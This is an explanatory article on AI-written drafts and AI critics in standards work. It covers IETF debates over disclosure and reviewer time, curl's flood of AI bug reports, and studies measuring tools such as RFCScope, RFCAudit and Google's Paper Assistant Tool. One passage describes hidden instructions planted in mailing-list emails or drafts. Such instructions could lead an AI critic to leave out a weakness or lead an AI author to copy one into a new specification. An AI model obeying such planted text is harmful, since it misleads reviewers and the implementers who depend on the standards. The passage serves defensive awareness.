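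The guidelines aren't binding. The June version, Carpenter's *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026), was an individual draft, and each body that publishes RFCs could set its own variations. In August, Farrell and Feng were still urging the IETF to develop guidelines for AI in discussions.

ISO and IEC have begun to allow more use of AI. ISO's earlier guidance told committee members not to use AI-generated text in any ISO content. IEC (2025) made an exception for tools that IEC itself provided, and the joint 2026 guidance extends this to tools from ISO and, in some cases, from national members. IEC and ISO list editing a draft for clarity, translating it and generating charts of research data as acceptable uses. They don't list writing new clauses, but they describe the list as illustrative. Members may not let AI replace their own part in decisions.

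The ban on putting drafts into privately obtained tools would cover personal AI agents such as Feng's Odyssey, but committee members could still use them to write emails.

IEEE's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Generated Text* require more detail. Authors must name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output and explain how extensively they used it. The rule covers papers submitted to IEEE publications, but not the standards that IEEE committees write. 3GPP doesn't appear to have published a rule on AI drafting.

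| Rules | May AI write the text? | Must authors disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, May 2026 (proposal) | Yes, if people take responsibility | Yes, if AI created a substantial part |
| Carpenter, August 2026 (proposal) | Yes, if people take responsibility | Expected in the final copy, but the rule may go |
| ISO, earlier guidance | No | Not applicable |
| IEC and ISO, 2026 | Only with approved tools; new clauses not listed | No specific rule |
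| IEEE, papers only | Yes | Yes, with the system and sections named |

IEEE's version would be the most useful to a standards body that wanted to check AI-written clauses more closely, because reviewers would know where to look from a list of sections, but not from a line in the acknowledgements saying that AI helped with a 60-page document. The list would have to accompany the draft during review.

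### When people hide their use of AI

Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on web standards, asked the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna whether disclosure rules could be enforced. The people whose drafts suffer most from AI writing may be the least likely to comply. Some may not know enough English to understand the rule, and others may be paid a bonus by their employer for every published RFC. A working group cannot reliably catch them either, since Jiménez found that signs of machine-written style often had other causes.

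A disclosure rule can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. According to APNIC, disclosure lets readers make an informed choice, including to avoid AI-assisted text. If many reviewers avoid it, an engineer who admits to using AI gets fewer useful comments than one who lies. Farrell and Feng also record a worry from the IETF's discussion that if everyone discloses, the notices may become as easy to ignore as cookie banners.

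Defenders of AI drafting can reply that the other safeguards don't depend on honesty. Under Carpenter's guidelines, authors are responsible for AI-written text whether or not they disclose it. Nottingham's guidance for AI assistants, in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, sets a useful standard for that responsibility: the person who sends a text must "understand and defend it, not just approve it". He has also written instructions that help AI create and review specifications that use HTTP, the protocol behind the web. He calls them "very promising" but at an early stage.

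A working group can test whether authors understand their text by asking about it, as the IESG did with the PauseID rules. Farrell and Feng would also let people ask openly on a mailing list how a sender is using AI, as long as it isn't an accusation. Someone could paste in an AI's answers to these questions, but that is harder in a live meeting.

Mechanical checks don't depend on disclosure either. A model checker that finds a missing case will find it whether the author was a person, an AI or a person who lied about using one. But a working group would have to run these checks on every draft, because if it checked only drafts with an AI label, anyone could avoid the checks by leaving the label off.

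## The case that AI text in either role costs reviewers too much

Checking every draft mechanically and questioning its authors both take up reviewers' time. Some IETF participants think AI-written text already takes too much of it, whether the AI is drafting a specification or commenting on one.

Anyone can now use AI to produce a ten-page draft or a list of 30 objections in about a minute. If 40 people on a mailing list each spend five minutes reading the result, the group loses more than three hours. Before AI, the writer usually spent longer on a text than any one reader did, which limited how much people sent.

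An AI's criticism can do harm even if nobody acts on it, because reviewers have to read it before they know whether they can ignore it, and that takes time away from the draft. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours for a draft and find one fault every four hours, so they would find ten on their own. Then 30 AI comments arrive, each taking half an hour to check. That uses 15 hours, and in the remaining 25 the reviewers find about six faults. The total is about nine if three of the comments are right, which is slightly worse than without the AI, and about 18 if 12 are right.

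In this example, the comments are worth reading if more than one in eight is right, because checking a comment takes an eighth of the time that reviewers need to find a fault themselves. That share must be higher if many of the correct comments are trivial or repeat what reviewers would have found anyway.

### What IETF participants complained about

Nick Hilliard started the February 2026 discussion of "AI slop" after seeing emails in a couple of working groups that seemed oddly ill-considered. Strangely polite follow-ups would then admit to a misunderstanding or deny there was a problem. He saw plenty of good uses for AI, such as overcoming the language barrier, but he feared that people would eventually burn out from putting time and thought into replies that an AI could answer within seconds.

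Kathleen Moriarty, who had asked about replay attacks when she reviewed the pause-and-resume draft in 2015, answered within the hour. She tells her students that she "cannot be the first person to read their assignment". AI-written work that a student hands in without reading usually takes her much longer to review than work the student wrote. She expected IETF work to follow a similar pattern, partly because much of it is too new for a language model to have learned about.

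Moriarty's rule works for both drafts and criticisms. An engineer who reads an AI's 30 objections before sending them to the working group might throw out 25, leaving the group five to check.

Job Snijders described working groups receiving AI-written drafts and then, apparently from different people, AI-written reviews of those drafts. He complained of an imbalance between the sender's effort and the burden on the receiver, and said that walls of AI text could easily turn into "a volumetric attack" on working groups, meaning one that overwhelms them by quantity.

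Snijders was replying to Rob Wilton, who had recently submitted a draft of guidelines written mostly by AI. Wilton thought the AI had probably written a much better first draft than he would have, and much faster. He had reviewed and improved the text before submitting it, and he told the people he asked to review it that AI had written most of it. He argued that participants who send rubbish will soon lose their colleagues' respect. Snijders replied that there are "zero consequences" after that.

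Wilton's argument is more convincing for people with a reputation to lose than for strangers, who have little to lose. A group that ignores all strangers will also miss good new engineers. John Levine said that arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, was so overwhelmed that some categories accepted papers only from people who had already submitted good ones or been recommended by someone who had. A similar rule would save IETF reviewers time, but it would be a big change for a body that lets anyone take part.

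### When readers can't tell who is writing

In his draft with Feng, Stephen Farrell complains that people who use AI don't seem to ask others what they mean. He suspects that the AI picks a likely meaning for an earlier message and treats it as settled. Losing those questions would seriously harm standards work. Farrell's own question about the PauseID began with a rule he could read in two ways, and he asked the authors which they meant.

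He also describes long, tangled messages, some of which arrive sooner than a person could have written them. Farrell concludes that readers who suspect a message is largely AI output can't be confident that they are talking to its sender, and that the only rational response seems to be to treat it like spam. He admits that this won't work if AI use becomes common or gets harder to spot. Treating these messages like spam would also discard good criticism. If Nicholas Wilson had asked an AI to write up the missing case in RFC 7728, and it had produced a very long report, a reader following this policy would have ignored the report even though it was correct.

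Readers may turn to AI to get through all these messages, which creates a security risk. Farrell and Feng warn that a mischievous participant could hide instructions for AI tools in an email, where people reading the list's archive might not see them. They assume that people who use AI will have to guard against such instructions anyway, so the only new thing may be that the IETF's archives would distribute them.

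Someone could also hide instructions for an AI in a draft. An AI critic that followed them might leave a weakness out of its report, and an AI author that used the draft as background might copy the weakness into a new specification. Human reviewers could still catch either problem, but a group that uses AI because it is short of time has fewer people checking the text.

### Effort as a sign of seriousness

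Mark Nottingham discussed this shortage of time in a July 2026 talk in Vienna. In the abstract, published on the page of the IETF's *Research and Analysis of Standard-Setting Processes Research Group*, he described the IETF as a community "whose value rests on a finite pool of expert attention". He told the meeting that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups and that some fully or partly autonomous bots seemed to be taking part. Writing an Internet-Draft used to take enough work to show that its author was serious, he said, but it shows less now that AI can write one. He worried that the IETF's openness had become a weakness, since it is "hard to recommend taking serious work to a circus".

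On one slide, Nottingham quotes Jon Peterson as saying that "rough consensus and running code" are "under direct and obvious threat from LLM-assisted participation". The first phrase is an old IETF motto meaning that groups decide by broad agreement and give weight to software that works. AI could undermine both, by filling a mailing list with messages of support and by making working programs easy to produce. Nottingham gave no source for the quotation, so it isn't clear when or where Peterson said it, or whether he explained it.

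Nottingham's slides have no figures for the flood, and *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026), presented at the same session, found only limited signs of one. Machine-like style appeared in the drafts from January to April but didn't seem to be growing, though Jiménez said it was too early to be sure. The median score for AI-like style ranged from 12% in one working group to 56% in another, mainly because abstract writing about frameworks looks more machine-made than descriptions of byte layouts. He suspected that more people were drafting with AI but tidying up the text before submitting it. The tool was set to count doubtful text as human-written, so it may have missed some AI drafts. It also didn't cover emails, which were the subject of Hilliard's complaint.

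Nottingham offered two free tools. One, ietf-llm, collects the IETF's public records so that an AI can answer questions about them, such as what objections a group is likely to raise to a proposal. The other, ietf-skill, gives AI assistants written advice on taking part: be brief and technical, cite only real sources and don't reopen settled questions. An engineer who used both might drop a weak proposal before anyone else had to read it. But careless senders are the least likely to install the tools, and making it easier to follow many working groups also makes it easier to write to them.

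Nottingham himself said that tools probably wouldn't be enough. He asked whether groups should give drafts less weight until they had agreed on the use cases, meaning what the new protocol would be for. An author would then gain little by submitting a finished AI draft early, and reviewers could wait to read it until they had decided that the problem was worth solving.

### What happened at curl

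The closest test of unsolicited AI criticism in large quantities comes from curl, a free program for transferring data. In *curl up 2026 summary*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg says curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its small security team has to read whatever strangers send, as an IETF working group does, but curl also used to pay for reports of security flaws through a "bug bounty", which working groups don't do.

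curl received nine reports in the last full week of December 2025, and only one was right. Some of the others took a long time to disprove, and one report ran to 736 lines, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. In January, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg had already tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but LWN, a news site about free software, says this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. He ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

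People who knew how to use AI were finding real faults all along. Two weeks before the 736-line report, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* noted that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Swedish news site as saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

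The bad reports then mostly stopped. By April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. His team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the reward for guessing. AI tools were also getting better, and curl's figures don't show how much either change contributed.

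Some reports that weren't vulnerabilities were about unclear documentation, as Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* mentions. These distract a security team, but a standards body would want them because unclear text is one of the faults it is trying to find.

The better reports still exhausted the team. They were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May the team was getting more than one a day. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told him they saw the same trend.

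Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The maintainers rested, reviewed changes they had been neglecting and filled gaps in the documentation. The break didn't end the backlog. In early October, they were preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in the 14 October release, which they had brought forward because of one especially significant flaw. One of the 22 was only curl's third vulnerability since 2021 with a severity of "high".

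Hilliard and Snijders complained about bad AI text, but curl's experience suggests that good AI criticism can be just as tiring, because somebody has to act on it. That work is still useful, since attackers could use the same tools to find the same flaws. A working group that received as many correct reports might have an even harder time. A programmer can often test a reported bug by running the code and then fix it, whereas a working group has to decide what a sentence means and agree on a new one.

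### Criticism that only the author reads

Supporters of AI critics can reply that curl's trouble came from strangers sending reports to a small team. An author can instead ask an AI to criticise a draft before anyone else sees it, so the false positives waste only the author's time. This avoids what the W3C Advisory Board calls "second-hand burdening". In the earlier example, the author would spend 15 hours checking the 30 comments, and the reviewers would keep all 40 of their hours.

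According to the IETF's *rasprg Meeting Notes*, Jie Bian recommended at a November 2025 panel that people use a language model as a reviewer while they write, because they think their own writing is clear when it may not be. Stenberg was trying something similar in December 2025, when he had two AI tools review his own changes to curl during the same weeks he was fending off slop.

Outside criticism can also be easier to handle if one skilled person filters it. In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week studying curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* says the week produced a list of 22 issues, one of which the team was already treating as a confirmed vulnerability. The team could work through one list from a known expert, without the duplicates that strangers using similar tools tend to send.

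Private criticism leaves no public log of the AI's reports, so a working group can't tell how much they shaped the draft. It also does little for published RFCs, whose authors may have moved on. Most of what is known about faults in those RFCs comes from unsolicited reports by people like Wilson.

The reply is also less useful to people who want AI to write drafts, because a draft eventually has to go to the working group. Wilton followed Moriarty's rule by reading and improving his AI-written guidelines before he submitted them. His reviewers still had a whole document to read, and he said it needed more work.

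## What AI critics have found, and how often they were right

If a reviewer takes half an hour to check an AI comment and four hours to find a fault unaided, AI comments save time if more than one in eight is right. In 2025, Pawagi and colleagues measured how often one AI critic is right about Internet standards by running their program, RFCScope, on 20 published RFCs.

### How 281 reports became 31

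RFCScope was tested on the 20 most recent Proposed Standards about the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The IETF had published all of them since November 2021, after review by working groups and the IESG, so any real fault RFCScope found was one those reviewers had missed.

RFCScope first collects relevant passages from the documents an RFC cites, which it needs to catch contradictions like the one over prefix lengths. It then divides the RFC into pieces short enough for a language model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed, checks each piece once for inconsistencies and once for underspecification. It uses descriptions and examples of seven kinds of error, which the team drew from its study of 273 errata. A separate run of o3-mini rechecks the reasoning behind each report and discards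 those that fail. Two of the study's authors, a third-year undergraduate and a recent graduate, then inspected the remaining reports.

| Stage | Reports left | Share that the inspectors kept in the end |
|---|---|---|
| First pass by AI | 281 | 11% |
| After the AI filter | 137 | 23% |
| After human inspection | 31 | – |

The first pass alone would have had a precision of just under one in eight. The filter removed 144 reports and roughly doubled the precision, but human inspectors still rejected 106 of the 137 that remained. RFC 9460 had the most reports left after filtering, with 20 of its original 38, and the inspectors kept three of them.

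The inspectors needed about five minutes per report. At that rate, 137 reports would take about eleven and a half hours, or 22 minutes for each finding they kept. Without the filter, they would have spent more than 23 hours, or about 45 minutes per finding.

In those five minutes, they reread the RFC and also looked at earlier drafts, mailing-list archives and the change histories that some working groups keep on GitHub. An earlier draft might show that somebody had deleted a definition by accident, while an email might show that a strange-looking omission was deliberate. At a standards body that keeps its discussions private, only insiders could check reports this way.

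To see how often the filter also threw away good reports, the team picked ten of the RFCs at random and read all 71 reports it had discarded for them. Only one was potentially valid. It concerned a section of RFC 9445 whose heading mentions DHCP, a protocol for configuring devices on a network, without the version, although the section covers only the version for IPv4. If the filter did equally well on the other ten RFCs, it lost about two such reports and saved the inspectors twelve hours.

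That test covers only faults that the first pass had reported, so it doesn't measure RFCScope's recall. One of the 20 documents, RFC 9250, contained a known contradiction. Products MUST protect against a certain kind of traffic analysis according to one section, but only SHOULD according to another. According to the RFC Editor, Lyra Naeseth reported this in April 2024, and a reviewer verified it within three weeks. Pawagi and colleagues counted only previously unreported faults, and RFCScope found none in RFC 9250. They didn't measure how many known errata it would have found.

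Of the 31 findings, 17 were inconsistencies and 14 were underspecifications. In the verified errata, inconsistencies outnumbered underspecifications by more than five to one. RFCScope may report too many underspecifications, but the difference could also arise if the errata system records inconsistencies more readily.

The results depended heavily on how the team set up the model. RFCScope found 20 of the 31 faults without the descriptions of error types, 16 without the passages from cited documents, and five without the division into pieces. An earlier method that gave a language model much more general instructions found one fault in the same RFCs. A low score from an AI critic may therefore reflect how people used the model more than the model's ability.

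### What the authors of the RFCs thought

The figure of 31 is the inspectors' own judgment. To test it, the team wrote to RFC authors, a few at a time to avoid overwhelming those who had written several. By the time the study came out, the team had answers on eight findings.

Pawagi and colleagues describe all eight as "confirmed", but the specification authors accepted only some of them as faults. Three became verified errata. For two more, the specification authors agreed that a clarification would help, though the text didn't qualify for an erratum. For the other three, they explained what the document meant and saw nothing to fix.

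One of the verified errata is in RFC 9619, "In the DNS, QDCOUNT Is (Usually) One", published in July 2024. QDCOUNT is the field that gives the number of questions in a DNS message. The last sentence of the introduction calls it "QDCODE", while the rest of the document uses the right name. The RFC Editor's record shows that Yixin Sun, one of RFCScope's developers, reported the mistake on 20 May 2025. A reviewer verified it the same day.

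The other two are similar. A table heading in RFC 9445 reads "Challenge" instead of "Access-Challenge", the name of the message. RFC 9704 cites RFC 6698 for the rules on validating DNS answers, but RFC 6698 doesn't contain them, and the RFC Editor's correction cites RFC 4033 instead. These are real errors, but the right answers were obvious, so reviewers could settle them within a day or so, and the errors probably wouldn't lead two companies to build incompatible products.

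The two partly confirmed findings could matter more. RFC 9224 explains how software finds the server with information about a domain name or IP address, by looking for the longest matching entry in a list. It gives a rule for ties between domain name entries but not between IP address entries, and the authors agreed that the same rule should apply to both. RFC 9471 discusses two domains that depend on each other's name servers, but not longer loops, in which A depends on B, B on C and C on A. The authors thought more explanation would be useful.

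If RFCScope had reported these gaps while the documents were still drafts, the editors could have added a sentence to fix them. The rate of three errata out of eight answers therefore understates how useful it would be before publication.

RFC authors rejected some findings because the omissions were deliberate. RFC 9461 lists a required setting as "alpn or equivalent" and never defines "equivalent", which its authors left open for protocols that don't exist yet. The examples in RFC 9464 leave out fields that appear in the diagrams because its authors wanted to show only the important ones. RFCScope described both passages correctly but missed the authors' intent, which the inspectors hadn't worked out from the public archives either.

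So the share of useful reports is probably below 23%. If the eight answers are typical, about 19 of the 31 findings would lead to a useful change and 12 would become errata. That would make 14% of the 137 reports that people inspected useful and raise the inspection time per useful finding from 22 to about 35 minutes. Eight answers are too few to be confident about this, but 14% is close to the 15–16% of reports that curl's security team was confirming as vulnerabilities in spring 2026.

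Even 35 minutes compares well with four hours, but the 35 minutes don't include the time spent by the RFCs' authors, who sometimes had to go back through years of discussion to answer. Pawagi and colleagues call this step slow and labour-intensive.

### Checking code against an RFC

The intent behind an RFC matters much less when the critic is checking a program for faults against the RFC. In *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of this kind, known as both RFCScan and RFCAudit, on code for six protocols from FRRouting and lwIP, two widely used free software packages.

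RFCAudit uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also an old model now. The model first summarises what each part of the code does. For each section of the RFC, it then selects the relevant code, requests more if needed, and checks whether the code does what the section requires. It rechecks its reasoning before reporting a bug. Checking a protocol took 81 minutes and cost about $5 on average.

It produced 83 reports, and the researchers judged 68 of them correct, a precision of 82%. Many reports described the same bug, so the 68 covered 47 separate bugs, seven of which people had already reported. Developers had confirmed or accepted a fix for all seven known bugs and 13 of the 40 new ones. The other 27 were still waiting for an answer.

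One confirmed bug was in FRRouting's code for Babel, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network. If a router loses all its usable routes to a destination but still has stored some that it can't currently use, the Babel RFC requires it to request updated information from its neighbours. FRRouting's code never checked for those stored routes, so a router could stay cut off even though a path existed. The developers accepted a fix.

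A reviewer can settle a report like this by checking what the RFC requires and what the code does. If the report is about the RFC itself, the reviewer also has to decide whether the wording is deliberate and whether engineers would really misunderstand it. The difference is clearest with omissions, because an RFC may leave something out to give engineers a free choice, while a program that leaves out a requirement has a bug.

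A fixed text to compare with doesn't by itself make an AI critic accurate. Zheng and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, the same RFC sections and told it to report only bugs it was completely sure of. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Copilot made 215 reports, and 36% were right. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model RFCAudit used, it made 538 reports, and 20% of a sample were right. With GPT-4o, it made 1,315 reports, and 11% of a sample were right.

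The researchers also tried RFCAudit without the step in which the model goes back over its reasoning. Its precision fell to 36%. This allows a rough comparison with RFCScope's filter:

| | Without the AI recheck | With the AI recheck |
|---|---|---|
| RFCScope, checking RFCs | 11% | 23% |
| RFCAudit, checking code against RFCs | 36% | 82% |

In both studies, the recheck roughly doubled precision. RFCAudit was more precise than the other tool even before the recheck, which would fit with a fixed text making each judgement easier. The tools also used different models, and code is more exact than English, so these differences may also have contributed.

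In *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations* (2025), Wu, Feng and colleagues used a similar comparison to check whether operating systems had kept up with changes to eight RFCs. They found 15 places where the code and the RFCs disagreed, across systems including Linux, FreeBSD and Android. They report an accuracy of 91%, but accuracy also counts cases in which a tool correctly reports no problem, so the figure can't be compared with RFCAudit's 82%.

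Tools like these treat the RFC as correct, but RFCs sometimes contain mistakes. Suppose an engineer knew that RFC 7598's limit of 128 was a mistake and wrote a program that accepted prefixes only up to 96. A tool that compared it with the RFC would report the correct program as faulty.

A working group that wants criticism of a new draft has fewer fixed texts for the critic to check it against. The critic can compare the draft's sections with each other, with the documents the draft cites, and with any decisions the group has written down. If the group hasn't written down its decisions, the critic has to guess what its members wanted.

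### A weakness in a signature scheme

RFCScope's verified errata were wording errors. An AI critic has also found a weakness in a clearly specified design, the digital signature method HAWK. Digital signatures let software check that a message or website comes from the right source. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new signature methods that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and HAWK had reached the third round of the selection process.

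Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional advice, mostly about managing the project.

Experts had examined HAWK for two years. They knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its mathematical structure would make an attack easier, but they hadn't established whether an attacker could find one. Claude found one, which cut the estimated work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

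Nobody had deployed HAWK, and attacks on its larger versions are still impractical. But to restore the intended security, its designers would have to double the key size, which would reduce the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. Anthropic told them about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the selection process.

Human experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, but they came close. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks nearly succeeded. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one with Ludo Pulles, thinks the two of them were one modest step away. A human researcher reached similar results in the same week as the AI, though later. Ducas considers the last step easier, because by then people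 know where they are trying to go.

No one can calculate a precision from this case, because Anthropic describes the attacks that worked and doesn't count the wrong ones Claude proposed. The case does give an idea of how much work it takes to check such a claim. The HAWK attack is a program, so anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. Claude also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack would need far too much data to carry out, so people had to check the mathematics. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

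Claude worked on HAWK as several cooperating agents. The first to consider the key idea rejected it as infeasible, but a second made it work. RFCScope's filter also relies on one AI's judgement of another's idea. It rarely discarded anything valuable when judging small faults in RFCs, but such a filter may be more likely to reject an idea that is both correct and surprising.

### A gap in a proof

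In another case from cryptography, the AI critic found a mismatch between two parts of the same document, much as RFCScope does. The document was Guan and Yogev (2025), *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Its original title was *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, according to zkSecurity's *LLMs reviewing cryptography papers*.

A SNARG is a very short proof that a long computation gave the right result. A phone could send a heavy calculation to a server and use a SNARG to check the answer without repeating the work. Cryptographers had long wanted to build SNARGs on LWE, a mathematical problem they believe is hard even for quantum computers. The preprint claimed to do this for a very broad class of computations.

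*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes how researchers gave the preprint to an internal version of Google's Gemini. They had the model review it, then criticise and revise its own review twice. In the final review, the model reported that a definition and a construction in the same section didn't match.

The construction uses random numbers to produce short digests of proofs. The definition required certain pairs of digests to be identical for every choice of those numbers, but the construction made them identical for nearly every choice. The security argument relied on there being no exceptions. An attacker could look for one of the rare bad choices and use it to prove a false statement.

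Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, checked the report independently and agreed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev accepted this, added a note to the preprint, and helped write the Gemini paper's account of the error. The preprint now makes a more limited claim in its abstract, which assumes one of its own building blocks as well as LWE.

This is much stronger confirmation than most of RFCScope's findings received. But it is one success that Google chose to publish, and Jain and Jin noted that the same review also contained less relevant complaints. Woodruff and colleagues don't say how many there were, so the review's precision is unknown.

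Human readers may have missed the gap because "always" and "almost always" are often interchangeable in cryptography.

### What would be left to criticise in a formal specification

If Guan and Yogev had written their proof in Lean, the proof checker would have rejected this step, because it showed "almost always" where the definition required "always". An AI critic has little to add on such errors once people have written a complete formal proof. But a proof checker wouldn't have caught the weakness in HAWK, because a formal proof of HAWK's security would have assumed that certain problems were hard to solve, and Lean doesn't check whether such assumptions are true.

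An AI critic of a formal specification would therefore be most useful for examining people's assumptions and whether their definitions match what they wanted. The RFCScope, RFCAudit and HAWK studies and the preprint did not test an AI critic on a specification in TLA+ or Lean, so they provide no precision figure for that task. It may well be harder than finding gaps in proofs, because it requires judging intent, which is where RFCScope's reports went wrong.

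### Satisfied users and confirmed errors

Writers know what they meant, so they can dismiss a mistaken report about their own document faster than an outsider can. Google tested giving AI reviews directly to writers with the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference whose papers consist largely of proofs. In November 2025, authors could have a Gemini-based tool, later named the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), review their papers before they submitted them. Woodruff promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that participation was optional and that the committee choosing the papers would not see the reviews.

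*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports an early survey in which 97% of responding authors found the feedback helpful and 97% said they would use the tool again. One author said it had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the paper's authors had missed for months and that made their proof entirely incorrect.

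Six months later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported fuller figures, including those from a second trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in January 2026. That trial used a version of the tool that also reviewed experiments.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
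|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Said it found a serious error in their theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |

A serious error here is one that was in a theoretical result and took more than an hour to fix. The 11.6% at STOC is about 14 authors, so many of the 97% who would use the tool again must have had papers in which it found no serious error.

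The tool also found inequalities that pointed the wrong way, missing symbols and off-by-one numbers, and 85% of the STOC authors said it had made their papers clearer. But satisfaction is a poor guide to how many serious errors a critic finds. ICML authors reported serious errors three times as often as STOC authors, yet slightly fewer of them wanted to use the tool again. Jayaram and colleagues think serious errors were more common at ICML because it isn't a theory conference and its papers may contain less rigorous proofs.

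Nearly half of the STOC authors did not rate the feedback as mostly factual, but almost all would use it again. An author who knows a proof well can quickly reject a mistaken objection, and finding one real error may be worth reading several mistaken objections. Outsiders checking the same reviews would have had to work through each objection, as RFCScope's inspectors did.

Authors also reported the serious errors themselves, without the kind of outside expert check that Jain and Jin made of the preprint. Authors are well placed to judge, and few would invent a mistake in their own work, but those who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer. ICML says the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers, so even if each of the 733 replies was about a different paper, the survey covered only about one in six.

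Jayaram and colleagues warn that authors who use the tool will remove their more obvious mistakes, which may make a weak paper look stronger than it is. Reviewers may then have to work harder to notice what is wrong.

They also tested a newer version of PAT on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. PAT reported 26 of the 29, a recall of 90%. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported 16 when they simply gave it each paper once.

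Running a model many times can raise recall, but it can also greatly reduce precision. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. After ten runs, the author would have to read about 100 problems to find one critical error. At five minutes per problem, the time RFCScope's inspectors needed for each report, that would take more than eight hours. PAT avoids some of this reading by dividing the paper among several AI reviewers, then merging their reports and removing duplicates. The researchers didn't count the false reports it made about those 26 papers, so the reading time needed to achieve its 90% recall is unknown.

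## Which errors AI critics miss or misread

An AI critic can check the proofs in a mathematical paper step by step. The missing sequence number in RFC 7728 is a different kind of fault, because the sentences about PAUSED messages are all reasonable but none of them covers the case that causes the problem.

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for faults like this in 5G specifications. They built an AI critic called SpecLens and compared it with AI models working without it.

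### Gaps and forks

A 5G specification uses a formal notation called ASN.1 to define the fields a message may contain, and English text to explain what a device must do when the message arrives. A message can fit the notation and still arrive at a moment the English text doesn't cover.

Dang and colleagues define this exactly by treating each device as a state machine. A device in state *s*, which includes its open connections and unfinished operations, receives a message *m*. Let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of outcomes the specification allows. If Δ has exactly one member, the specification settles the case. If Δ is empty, the specification has a gap, because it gives no rule. If Δ has two or more members, the specification has a fork, because products can follow it and still behave differently.

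While RFC 7728 is missing a sequence number, RFC 2136, which lets computers update DNS records, has a rule that servers can implement in different ways. A server that accepts an update must raise a serial number, but the RFC doesn't specify by how much. When the researchers sent several DNS servers one update containing three changes, BIND and Knot raised the number by one, and Technitium raised it by three. Most software only checks whether the number has gone up, but a program that predicts the next number exactly could work with BIND and fail with Technitium.

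Editors repair a gap by writing a new rule, and they repair a fork by narrowing the existing rule or giving devices a way to agree on which behaviour to use.

Some forks are also contradictions. If a computer tries to add a DNS record that already exists, but with a different expiry time, the server should ignore the addition under one passage of RFC 2136 and replace the old record under another. Two of the servers kept the old time and two adopted the new one.

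A critic can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to find a gap it must first think of the right situation to check. A message with 20 optional fields can arrive in 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and the device might be in any of several states each time. Even a critic that thinks of the right case must still check that no other clause covers it.

### A command to release a session that has ended

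A phone can have several data sessions open at once. To close some of them, the network sends the base station a release command that lists them by number. Suppose a phone has sessions 1 and 2 open and the command lists 1 and 3, although session 3 has already ended. Live networks routinely produce out-of-date entries like this, and the specification has no rule for them.

Dang and colleagues tested two free programs for running 5G base stations, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN. In this situation, OpenAirInterface skips session 3, closes session 1 and leaves the phone connected through session 2. srsRAN rejects the whole command and then disconnects the phone, so the user loses session 2 as well.

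Neither program breaks a rule. An engineer who reads the instructions for closing a session could easily overlook that they assume the session is open. One more sentence would fill the gap, but the standards body would have to decide whether base stations should ignore the old number or report it.

### How SpecLens searches

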